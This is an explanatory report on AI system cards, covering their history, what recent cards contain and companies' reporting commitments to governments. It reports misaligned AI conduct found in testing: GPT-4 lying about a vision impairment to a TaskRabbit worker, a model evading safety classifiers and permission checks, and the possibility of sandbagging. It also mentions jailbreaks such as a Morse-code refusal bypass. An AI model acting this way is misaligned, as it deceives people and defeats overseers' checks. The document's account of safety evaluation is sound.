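# System cards at frontier AI developers: who publishes them, when, and in how much detail

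## What is a system card, and what does one contain?

A system card is a document in which an AI developer reports how it tested a new model, what risks it found and why it judged release acceptable. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish system cards. Other developers publish similar documents that vary widely in length. A card is often the best evidence outsiders have on whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, because the developers run most of the tests themselves, some of them on versions never released to the public.

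"Model card" is the older term, and developers have never clearly distinguished it from "system card". According to the change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company replaced "model card" with "system card" on page 13, but four days later it still referred to the "Opus 4.5 model card" in the log. The word "card" covers both.

### The model card proposal

The idea goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a paper by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, presented at a conference in January 2019. The paper said that machine learning models came with no standard documentation, even where they affected medical care, hiring or policing. Researchers had found biases in commercial face recognition and in filters for toxic comments, but only after the systems were in use and the people they failed had spoken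 up. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

The card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed is one or two pages long and has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They cared most about how developers presented the results. A single accuracy figure can hide the fact that a model works well for most people but badly for some, so they wanted scores broken down by group (such as age, sex or skin type) and by combinations of groups, with confidence intervals where possible.

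"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards. One covers a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. When it labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong far more often for older men than for other groups. The other covers a filter for toxic comments, whose first version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The fifth version treated such terms more evenly, and the paper gives this as a reason to revise a card with every new version of a model.

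"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and says that cards are unlikely to be standardised soon in enough detail to prevent misleading ones. It recommends outside audits and adversarial testing as well. It also assumes that a developer will publish the card after a careful review has found that the benefits of release outweigh the risks, and none of the card's nine proposed sections covers the case for releasing the model.

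### From the model to the system

Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) argues that model cards miss the larger system to which a model usually belongs. For instance, an image classifier may be part of a filter that flags harmful content or a recommender that picks what a user might like. Meta's first system card, a February 2022 pilot, covered the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed and was meant for ordinary users as well as experts. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the concept, on the argument that risk arises in the whole chain from data through model to product. Meta also noted that too much detail about a system can help people attack it, which remains a problem.

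OpenAI took up the term in 2022 for a document about the risks of a release and what the company had done about them, whereas Meta had used it for an explanation to users of how a product worked. OpenAI's meaning became the usual one. During the limited first release of DALL·E 2, a model that makes images from text, OpenAI published "Risks and Limitations" and stored it under the file name "system-card". According to its opening lines, reproduced in the AI Incident Database (a public archive of reports on AI failures), the document gives initial findings on the model's risks and on the measures against them. A press article in the same database contrasts this with the release of GPT-3, an earlier text model that OpenAI had made available to selected developers and companies while scholars were still testing it for bias.

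OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* names model cards and system cards as its inspiration, and it separates improvements in the model from safeguards around it. The safeguards include ChatGPT's refusal to write image prompts on some sensitive subjects, and classifiers (smaller programs that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable) that check what users type. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, had already set the pattern for rivals.

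### Inside a card of 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September 2026, the day the model was released. Its summary opens with the same headings, in the same order, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which appeared three weeks earlier. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different levels of safeguards, Fable for general use and Mythos for vetted customers. The earlier card's contents list shows roughly how much space each topic gets.

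| Part | Pages | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | Training, model versions, outside testers |
| Evaluations under the safety framework | 31 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, risk from misalignment |
| Cyber | 14 | Hacking ability and the safeguards against its misuse |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias |
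| Agentic safety | 13 | Misuse and manipulation of the model when it acts on a computer |
| Alignment | 49 | Deception, disregard of limits, evasion of oversight |
| Model welfare | 27 | Whether the model has interests of its own, and how it fares |
| Capabilities | 40 | Scores on ordinary benchmarks |

The account of training takes about a page. Anthropic lists public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, describes its web crawler, and says the model's knowledge ends in June 2026. The passage doesn't give the size of the model or its training data. It also omits basic details of how groups are distributed in the data, which Mitchell and colleagues asked for as a minimum when companies keep their training data private.

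Dangerous-capability evaluations come next. They test whether a model could give serious help with, for example, biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. Developers compare the results with thresholds, which are the capability levels at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 reached CB-1 but not CB-2, mainly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. On automated AI research, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 was at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1 and still far from replacing Anthropic's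 researchers.

Testers can wrongly conclude that a model lacks an ability if they don't try hard enough to draw it out. They call this effort elicitation, and it involves using prompts, tools or extra training to bring out everything a model can do. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score badly on a virology test whatever it knows, so developers also test "helpful-only" versions, which have little or no safety training. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 to measure how well the model could plan and run a covert influence campaign in simulation. It did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Models may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card has a separate section on that possibility.

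Even thorough testing can leave it unclear whether a model has reached a threshold. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed too easy to show differences between strong models.

The safeguard tests measure how the model responds to harmful requests and how easily someone can make it misbehave. Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal drugs. In longer conversations it improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic also tested it as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer by itself, without the additional safeguards used in production. Under those conditions Opus 5.5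 helped with legitimate and dual-use security work more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests less often. Customers use the model with those safeguards on, so the low refusal rate reflects the model's own training and doesn't predict what help a criminal would get from the product.

Alignment tests examine what a model does of its own accord. Anthropic relies heavily on an automated audit that puts the model through simulated situations. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the audit used roughly 2,000 of them for Opus 5.5. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), reports the best scores of any model so far. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also reviewed training data, examined the model's internal workings and monitored its use by staff. In fewer than 0.01% of the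 monitored outputs, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started subordinate agents with those checks switched off.

Anthropic did most of this testing itself. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, was one of the outside testers and examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR took no payment, had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. It drafted the summary for the card, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. Anthropic writes that external testing was consistent with its own finding on AI research. This support is weaker than it may sound because METR did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

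The Mythos 5.1 card has no separate chapter on the release decision. The reasons appear in the executive summary and the conclusions of the risk sections, and mostly match safeguards to findings. For example, Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 at CB-1 and released it with the biological safeguards already used on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Because of the model's capabilities, Anthropic also chose a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards) while it works to reduce the number of harmless requests its classifiers block.

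Developers can also release a model in stages. In a preview, the public or selected users can already use the model, and at general availability the developer calls it final. The page for OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* describes a preview for a limited number of trusted users, then a wider beta in July 2022. Whether a card is late can depend on which stage counts as release. A developer that counts only general availability can leave a model in public use for weeks before it considers a card due. For Opus 5.5, there were zero days between first public availability and the publication of the card.

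### Neighbouring documents

Much of a system card makes sense only alongside other documents, such as the developer's safety framework. A safety framework is a standing policy on which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Some developers publish a model's results under their framework in a separate framework report, but Anthropic and OpenAI put most of them in the card. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a "Preparedness Assessment", with evaluations for thresholds named High and Critical.

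A risk report appears periodically and assesses the risk from all of a developer's models together. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low and refers readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for the full argument. Despite its title, Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report of February 2026 is closer to a framework report, because it covers a single model, Opus 4.6.

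A technical report describes how a developer built a model and how well it performs, and it may contain no safety tests. California's SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report.

AI documentation has no standard format. Sidhpurwala and colleagues note that Microsoft publishes Transparency Notes, while Google uses the term model card. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and counted 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings. The Hugging Face cards outnumber the leading models by twenty to one, so the count probably describes the wider field better than it describes the biggest developers.

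Developers can change a system card after publishing it. In the weeks after Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 card, it made a minor correction to a benchmark score, from 70.7% to 70.6%. It also changed the wording of a commitment from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models", and explained that this was to match what it had originally promised. The change in wording could matter a good deal to someone checking whether Anthropic had kept the commitment.

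### Reading a single result

SecureBio, an outside group that assesses biological risks, tested whether OpenAI's new flagship model would refuse requests for help in evading screening. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that the model rarely refused in some set-ups and refused every time in others, so a summary could truthfully report either result.

The first statement holds for an early variant with the system-level classifiers switched off. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. A test without classifiers measures the behavior trained into the model itself, while a test with all safeguards on measures what customers will encounter. SecureBio also had a version with neither kind of biological safeguard, which is the one to use for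 testing what the model can do. Labels do not always make clear which kind of version was tested. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic describes Mythos in one place as having more permissive safeguards than Fable and in another as having none.

SecureBio compared the early variant with earlier pre-release models, such as GPT-6 Astra, that it had also tested with the classifiers off. A comparison with a model whose classifiers were on would have shown little about training. Comparisons between companies are harder because a developer may not have tested the rival's model itself. Anthropic generally takes other developers' figures from their own publications or from public leaderboards.

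The number of questions also affects how much a test result shows. Suppose a model refuses all *n* requests in a test, and that the requests are independent of one another. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the result, which is about 26% after ten requests and about 1% after 300. Anthropic's launch post reports that Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts to cut the loading times of a web app. The success rate is 97.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 87% to above 99%. The forty attempts seem to concern one app, in which case the figure measures how reliably the model does one job and is weak evidence of how it would do on others.

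## How did the practice spread after GPT-4?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a 98-page technical report. About 60 of those pages were a system card on the model's risks, which OpenAI also published separately. Within a year Google, Anthropic and Meta had each published a comparable document, though only Anthropic's, for Claude 3, came close to OpenAI's in its treatment of dangerous capabilities.

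### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes how the company worked with more than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and education. They red-teamed the model, meaning they attacked it to find its flaws. OpenAI began recruiting them in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training. It acknowledged that most of them had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably affected what they looked for.

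The card covers twelve risk areas. Several were familiar from earlier language models, including false statements, hateful content, bias and privacy. OpenAI added the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the possibility of a model seeking power, and the danger that releasing GPT-4 would speed up a race between AI companies.

Many of the examples in the GPT-4 system card compare two versions of the model. "GPT-4-early" could follow instructions but had minimal safety training, and "GPT-4-launch" was the version for release. When a tester asked where to find unlicensed guns for sale, the early version pointed to a website and the launch version refused. OpenAI warned that it had cherry-picked these examples, so they show that the safety training could work but are weak evidence of how often it did. When OpenAI gave rates, it mostly compared GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5, and it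 reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content. It also included jailbreaks that still worked on the launch version.

The red-teamers put the same questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 sometimes shortened the research by several hours with no loss of accuracy, but many of its answers were too vague to use or contained errors that would have delayed an attacker. OpenAI didn't report how many questions the red-teamers asked.

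In the best-known test, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. In one task, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

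ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at replicating themselves, but it could not fine-tune the model and never had access to the final version, which OpenAI said was better at some of the things that had limited the earlier ones. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version with fine-tuning for a reliable judgement, but released GPT-4 without waiting for that test.

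OpenAI justified the release only briefly, as a balance between minimising risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. It named no test result that would have stopped the launch. It had also asked forecasters how the release might intensify competition between developers, and the GPT-4 system card includes their prediction that waiting another six months would reduce this pressure.

OpenAI disclosed much less about how it had built the model. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" and said it planned to share more with selected outside parties. Mitchell and colleagues had designed the model card partly to document training data, but OpenAI's version gave far less information about the model's origins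 and far more about its dangers.

OpenAI published the GPT-4 system card on launch day, but Microsoft announced the same day that its Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks. The card also excluded GPT-4's ability to interpret images. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with impaired vision, began building a product with that feature in March, and OpenAI covered the feature in the *GPTV System Card* in September.

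### The first cards from Google, Anthropic and Meta

Google was the first of the three, 57 days after GPT-4. *Introducing PaLM 2* announced on 10 May 2023 that the model was open to developers, and Google released a technical report containing a model card alongside it. In its own summary, Google lists evaluations of harm and bias, work on toxic language, and an analysis of how the training data represents people. These are the concerns of the original model card paper, which Google researchers helped write. The report had no counterpart to OpenAI's tests of weapons knowledge or autonomy.

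Anthropic published a model card for Claude 2 in July. The launch post, *Claude 2* (2023), reports that the model was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses to a large set of harmful prompts. It gives no underlying rates, so failures could have fallen from 20% to 10%, or from 2% to 1%. In *Model reporting and information sharing*, Anthropic promised a model card with every future release, but it kept the documentation for small updates short. The two-page *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* covers honesty and the recall of long documents, and includes no dangerous-capability evaluations. Anthropic's reason was that Claude 2.1 was not a new base model.

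Meta's Llama 2 followed a week after Claude 2. It was an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download the trained parameters and run it. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes red-teaming by more than 350 people, including employees, contract workers and outside vendors. Meta measured progress by how many prompts a tester could find per hour that made the model break its rules. For the smallest model, the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45. The paper gives only one sentence to tests on nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and describes the findings as "marginal". Still, Meta held back a version with 34 billion parameters because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently.

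Touvron and colleagues also compared the model before and after fine-tuning. On one benchmark, the largest version's toxic output fell from 24.6% to 0.01%. The results from before fine-tuning described a model that people could use, because Meta released the pretrained Llama 2, which had no safety training, alongside the fine-tuned one. OpenAI had kept GPT-4-early to itself. Meta also disclosed much more about training than OpenAI had, including the sizes of the models, the 2 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training data and the 3.3 million hours of processor time.

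Google released its next major model, Gemini 1.0, in December 2023. *Gemini* (2023) describes a process of impact assessments, safety policies, evaluations and mitigations before deployment. It gives parameter counts for the small Nano models that run on phones, but not for the larger Pro and Ultra. The current text is a later revision, since it refers to Google's chatbot as "formerly known as Bard", a name Google dropped in February 2024. It includes results from dangerous-capability evaluations, but these may not have been in the December version.

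Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, from March 2024, resembles the GPT-4 card most closely. It covers weapons, hacking and autonomy, and adds thresholds that Anthropic set before testing.

| Document | Date | Delay | Form and length | Shared with the GPT-4 card | Missing or different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 card | 14 March 2023 | 0 days (35 counting Bing) | Separate card, 60 pages | – | – |
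| Google, PaLM 2 report | 10 May 2023 | 0 days | Technical report with a model card inside | Tests for bias and toxic language | No weapons or autonomy tests |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 card | 11 July 2023 | 0 days | Separate model card | Tests on harmful prompts | ARC's work with Anthropic described on a separate page |
| Meta, Llama 2 paper | 18 July 2023 | 0 days | 77-page paper; the card is the last page | Large red-teaming effort, brief weapons tests, before-and-after comparison | No autonomy test; more detail on training |
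| Google, Gemini 1.0 report | 6 December 2023 | 0 days for Pro | Technical report, later revised | Safety evaluations and mitigations | No separate card; dangerous-capability results in the revised text |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 card | 4 March 2024 | 0 days | Separate model card, more than 28 pages | Weapons, cyber and autonomy tests | Results compared with preset thresholds |

Page counts are a poor guide to how much a developer disclosed about risk. The Llama 2 paper is longer than the GPT-4 card, but its main safety section takes up about 12 of its 77 pages, with further details in an appendix. The model card at the end of the paper contains no evaluation results, only references to the sections that do. Anthropic covered its tests for catastrophic risk from Claude 3 in about three pages, but those pages include pass marks, which the much longer GPT-4 card lacks.

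### How particular tests passed between developers

Autonomy testing spread from OpenAI to Anthropic. The GPT-4 card reported an exploratory study by an outside group, ARC. A year later, Anthropic ran its own version on Claude 3, with five tasks that included writing a self-spreading program and stealing customers' access keys to an AI service. A model reached the warning level if it passed at least half of the tasks, and it passed a task if it succeeded in at least 10% of attempts. Anthropic reported that Claude 3 failed at least three of the five tasks, though it passed a simplified version of one.

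Ten attempts are too few to measure a 10% success rate well. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row. Anthropic sometimes stopped before ten attempts, usually because the model had made no meaningful progress. Anthropic's description of how the model failed is therefore more informative than the number of successes. Claude 3 gave up easily, made simple mistakes and couldn't fix a fault when training a model on several processors at once.

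The comparison with search engines also became more rigorous. OpenAI's red-teamers had tried the same questions on GPT-4 and on search tools. For Claude 3, Anthropic ran a trial in which one group answered harmful biological questions with the model's help and a control group used only Google. An improvement of more than 25% in non-experts' accuracy would have triggered a closer review. Anthropic believed that a version without safeguards improved accuracy slightly and saved some time. With safeguards on, neither measure changed. The card omits the sizes of these effects, so readers can't tell how close the result came to the 25% threshold.

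Anthropic reported results tied to a safety framework before OpenAI, which had no such framework when it released GPT-4. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and the Claude 3 card was the policy's first full test. OpenAI had set the original pattern for system cards, but it followed Anthropic on this element. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) appeared months after the model and rated it under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. By *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google was testing models for dangers listed in its Frontier Safety Framework, including cyberattacks, weapons and deceptive behavior.

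Even with thresholds, people had to interpret the results. Claude 3 scored 30% on one task that involved finding software vulnerabilities, above the 20% needed to pass a single class of task. Anthropic's threshold required passes in at least two of six classes, and security experts also had to judge that the model showed a researcher's intuition. The experts read the transcripts and were not worried, mainly because the model had needed substantial hints.

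Developers have been slower to name their outside testers. OpenAI named ARC in 2023 and listed its red-teamers individually in the GPT-4o card. The Claude 3 card mentions unnamed "expert consultants" in its account of the biological tests. The Gemini 2.5 report says Google's outside testers included domain experts and "a government body", but doesn't name them. Readers who don't know who the testers were can't check their expertise or their independence from the developer.

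### Did the others copy OpenAI?

The clearest evidence of copying is the use of exam scores. OpenAI had promoted GPT-4 with its scores on tests designed for people, especially a simulated bar exam on which it placed in the top 10%. Four months later, Anthropic opened its announcement of Claude 2 with scores on the bar exam and the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. The Claude 3 card has a table of scores on such exams, with GPT-4's alongside. Anthropic went through the appendices of OpenAI's report to work out how many worked examples GPT-4 had received before each exam. Anthropic clearly knew the report in detail and wanted to match GPT-4's performance. This suggests that someone there probably read the system card just as closely.

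Developers credited older work for their safety material. Touvron and colleagues cite Mitchell's proposal and Google's PaLM 2 report as the templates for their card, and don't cite OpenAI there. OpenAI credited earlier model cards and system cards in a footnote on the GPT-4 card's first page of text. Anthropic had published research on red-teaming in 2022, and OpenAI plotted an Anthropic model's score on a test of truthfulness next to GPT-4's. The two companies were reading each other's research before either had published a long card for a language model.

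The two companies also shared people, since former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. One of them, Dario Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice president of research (WinBuzzer, 2023). They could have brought a way of thinking about risk with them, but not the system card format, because they left before OpenAI published its first card in 2022. ARC is a more direct link. Anthropic reports in *Red teaming and model evaluations* that ARC had tested its systems too, for the same abilities to gather resources, self-replicate and resist shutdown. The similarity between the two companies' autonomy tests may owe as much to ARC as to the GPT-4 card. ARC's evaluation team later became METR, which tested Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026.

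Anthropic published "model cards" for Claude 2 and Claude 3 and covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an addendum. It adopted OpenAI's term, "system card", with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The delay is only weak evidence that Anthropic wasn't imitating OpenAI, since a company can copy a document's contents and keep its own title.

Other developers therefore seem most likely to have imitated OpenAI in publishing a substantial account of a major release's dangers, and least likely to have imitated its choice of tests. The dates are consistent with this but do not prove it. OpenAI had spent about seven months on testing and preparation, so the 57 days between GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were probably too few for Google to plan and run a new testing programme, though enough to change how it wrote up the results. Meta had longer, since it trained Llama 2 between January and July 2023, and could have changed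 both its tests and its paper after March. The promises that companies made to the White House on 21 July 2023 cannot fully explain the spread of the practice, because the PaLM 2, Claude 2 and Llama 2 documents were already public.

Developers also revise these documents after launch, so a launch date doesn't reliably show when a passage was written. Google revised its Gemini report, and Anthropic attached two addenda to the Claude 3 card during 2024. The GPT-4 card has changed too. It now describes a way to get past the model's refusals by using Morse code to request pictures from DALL·E 3, which OpenAI released about six months after GPT-4. Readers need the original files to establish which company was the first to publish a test.

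## What did companies promise governments about reports on their models, and did it matter?

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on their significant new models. The G7 governments asked developers for similar reports that October, and sixteen companies made a related promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Breaking these promises carries no penalty, and none of the texts sets a deadline for publishing a report.

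### The White House commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, first signed by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the sixth, the companies undertook to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations, any limitations that affect what the model is suitable for, the model's effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. In the first commitment, the companies also agreed to describe their red-teaming and safety procedures in these reports.

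The only models "within scope" of the July text are those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and DALL·E 2 as examples of released models that a new one would have to beat. Ee and O'Brien call this focus on frontier models notable in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. "Current" could mean July 2023, in which case the promise covers every later model stronger than GPT-4. If the frontier instead moves with each release, the promise covers only a model that is the strongest in the world when it appears, and a company that is always in second place would never have to publish a report.

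Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) kept the promise about reports but changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. This suited a group with few frontier developers. A company far behind OpenAI would now have to report on each new flagship, though not on a smaller or cheaper model. The September text doesn't mention the original seven companies, so it is unclear whether the new scope applies to them. Apple signed in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

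### The Hiroshima code and the OECD's reporting framework

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions for developers. The third is to publish a transparency report with "meaningful information" about every significant new release and keep it up to date. The suggested contents closely follow the White House list, with risks to human rights added. The code covers "the most advanced AI systems" without requiring a new model to outperform existing ones, so it probably applies to more releases than the July text.

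The G7 governments addressed the Hiroshima code to developers, which may endorse it, but it has no list of signatories. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* praised it for extending the White House commitments beyond the United States, and Anthropic counts it among its commitments.

The G7 also promised to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations followed the code, and assigned this to the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD launched a reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists thirteen companies that had agreed to take part and gives 15 April as the first deadline. The OECD had published reports from twelve of them by 23 April, and Amazon's followed on 31 October.

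By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, from organisations as different as OpenAI and a preparatory school in Korea. The OECD does not review or verify them. The reports describe an organisation's practices as a whole, as Observatorio Global UDLAP points out, rather than individual models. A company could therefore file one every year and still release a model without a system card.

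Meta and xAI have never filed a report. In May, the OECD (2026) launched a revised version of the framework, which more than 50 organisations, including Mistral and Amazon, pledged to use. The OECD's list had no report from Mistral or Amazon under the new version by 19 November.

### The Seoul commitments

In the main promise at Seoul, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen organisations each agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each framework had to include thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable without further safeguards. The organisations also committed not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

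In a list of "current best practices", the companies agree to report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short, and their "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". This repeats most of the heading of the White House's sixth commitment but leaves out the details beneath it, including safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. Paragraph I commits the companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and paragraph VII commits them to be publicly transparent about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI. Together, these paragraphs still require companies to publish something about their risk assessments, though not necessarily a card for each model.

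The table shows which companies signed which commitments. The information on frameworks comes from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, as it stood in March 2025.

| Company | White House | Seoul, May 2024 | Framework in METR's index | First OECD report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | April 2025 |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | October 2025 |
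| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Inflection | July 2023 | Yes | No | None |
| Cohere | September 2023 | Yes | Yes | October 2026 |
| IBM | September 2023 | Yes | Summary of existing practices only | None |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | Not among the first 16 | Yes | None |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | No | April 2025 |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | No | No | None |
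| Apple | July 2024 | No | No | None |
| xAI | No | Yes | Draft | None |
| Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | No | Yes | No | None |
| G42, Naver | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Samsung | No | Yes | For AI on devices only | None |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | None |

xAI signed at Seoul but never joined the White House commitments, so anyone who accuses it of breaking a promise about reports has to rely on the thinner Seoul wording. The UK government added more organisations to the Seoul list by February 2025. METR's index names 01.AI and Minimax among those that had agreed to the commitments but not yet published a framework.

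### Where the wording leaves room

Neither the White House nor the G7 defined a "significant" release. This matters for Claude 2.1, which Anthropic released four months after signing and covered only in a two-page appendix because it was not a new base model. A critic could object that customers were still getting a new model. But Claude 2.1 was probably not stronger than GPT-4, so the July text may not have required any report.

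The texts are also vague about timing, and they don't specify whether a preview counts as a release. The best argument for publication at launch comes from the introduction to the July text, where the White House wrote that companies have a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and that this includes testing the systems and making the results public. A company could correctly reply that the introduction isn't one of the eight commitments, and that the sixth sets no date. But the reason given for the sixth commitment is that users should understand the limitations of the systems they use, and a card published three months late doesn't help people who used the model in the meantime.

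The exceptions differ too. The sixth White House commitment let companies leave out dangerous-capability evaluations that would be irresponsible to publish, but it has no exception for trade secrets. The Seoul text also lets companies withhold details that would "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and the companies make that judgment themselves.

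Under the Seoul text, companies should still share withheld details with trusted parties, such as their home governments, "as appropriate". An outsider who finds little detail in a system card therefore can't tell whether the company broke its commitment or gave the rest to officials in private. There was already reason to doubt that companies would share privately. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access.

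On the day of the first White House announcement, an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) noted that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

### How well did companies keep their promises?

The most detailed study of the White House commitments is by Wang and colleagues. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text, and scored all sixteen signatories on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if those documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team discussed any disagreement.

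The two researchers initially agreed on 75.6% of the scores. The companies earned about half the available points, so two people scoring at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The researchers' agreement was therefore only about midway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September.

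Seven of the indicators concern public reports, and companies averaged 64% on them. Anthropic earned all seven points. Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia earned six. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Cohere earned five, and Apple earned one. By these figures, the July signatories averaged 76% on reporting and the September signatories 61%, a much smaller gap than on the commitments as a whole.

All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five earned the point for reporting safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This is the most important result for system cards, but the totals hide it. IBM and Nvidia scored higher than OpenAI on reporting without that point, because a statement about appropriate uses counts as much as an account of safety tests. The two points OpenAI lost were for limitations and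 appropriate uses.

The study could not detect late or missing cards because Wang and colleagues looked only at each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, whereas the companies had promised a report on every significant release in scope. A company could publish a good document for its flagship, skip the next two models and lose no points. Losing a point also does not prove that a company broke its promise, since some signatories mainly use other companies' models and may never have released one in scope.

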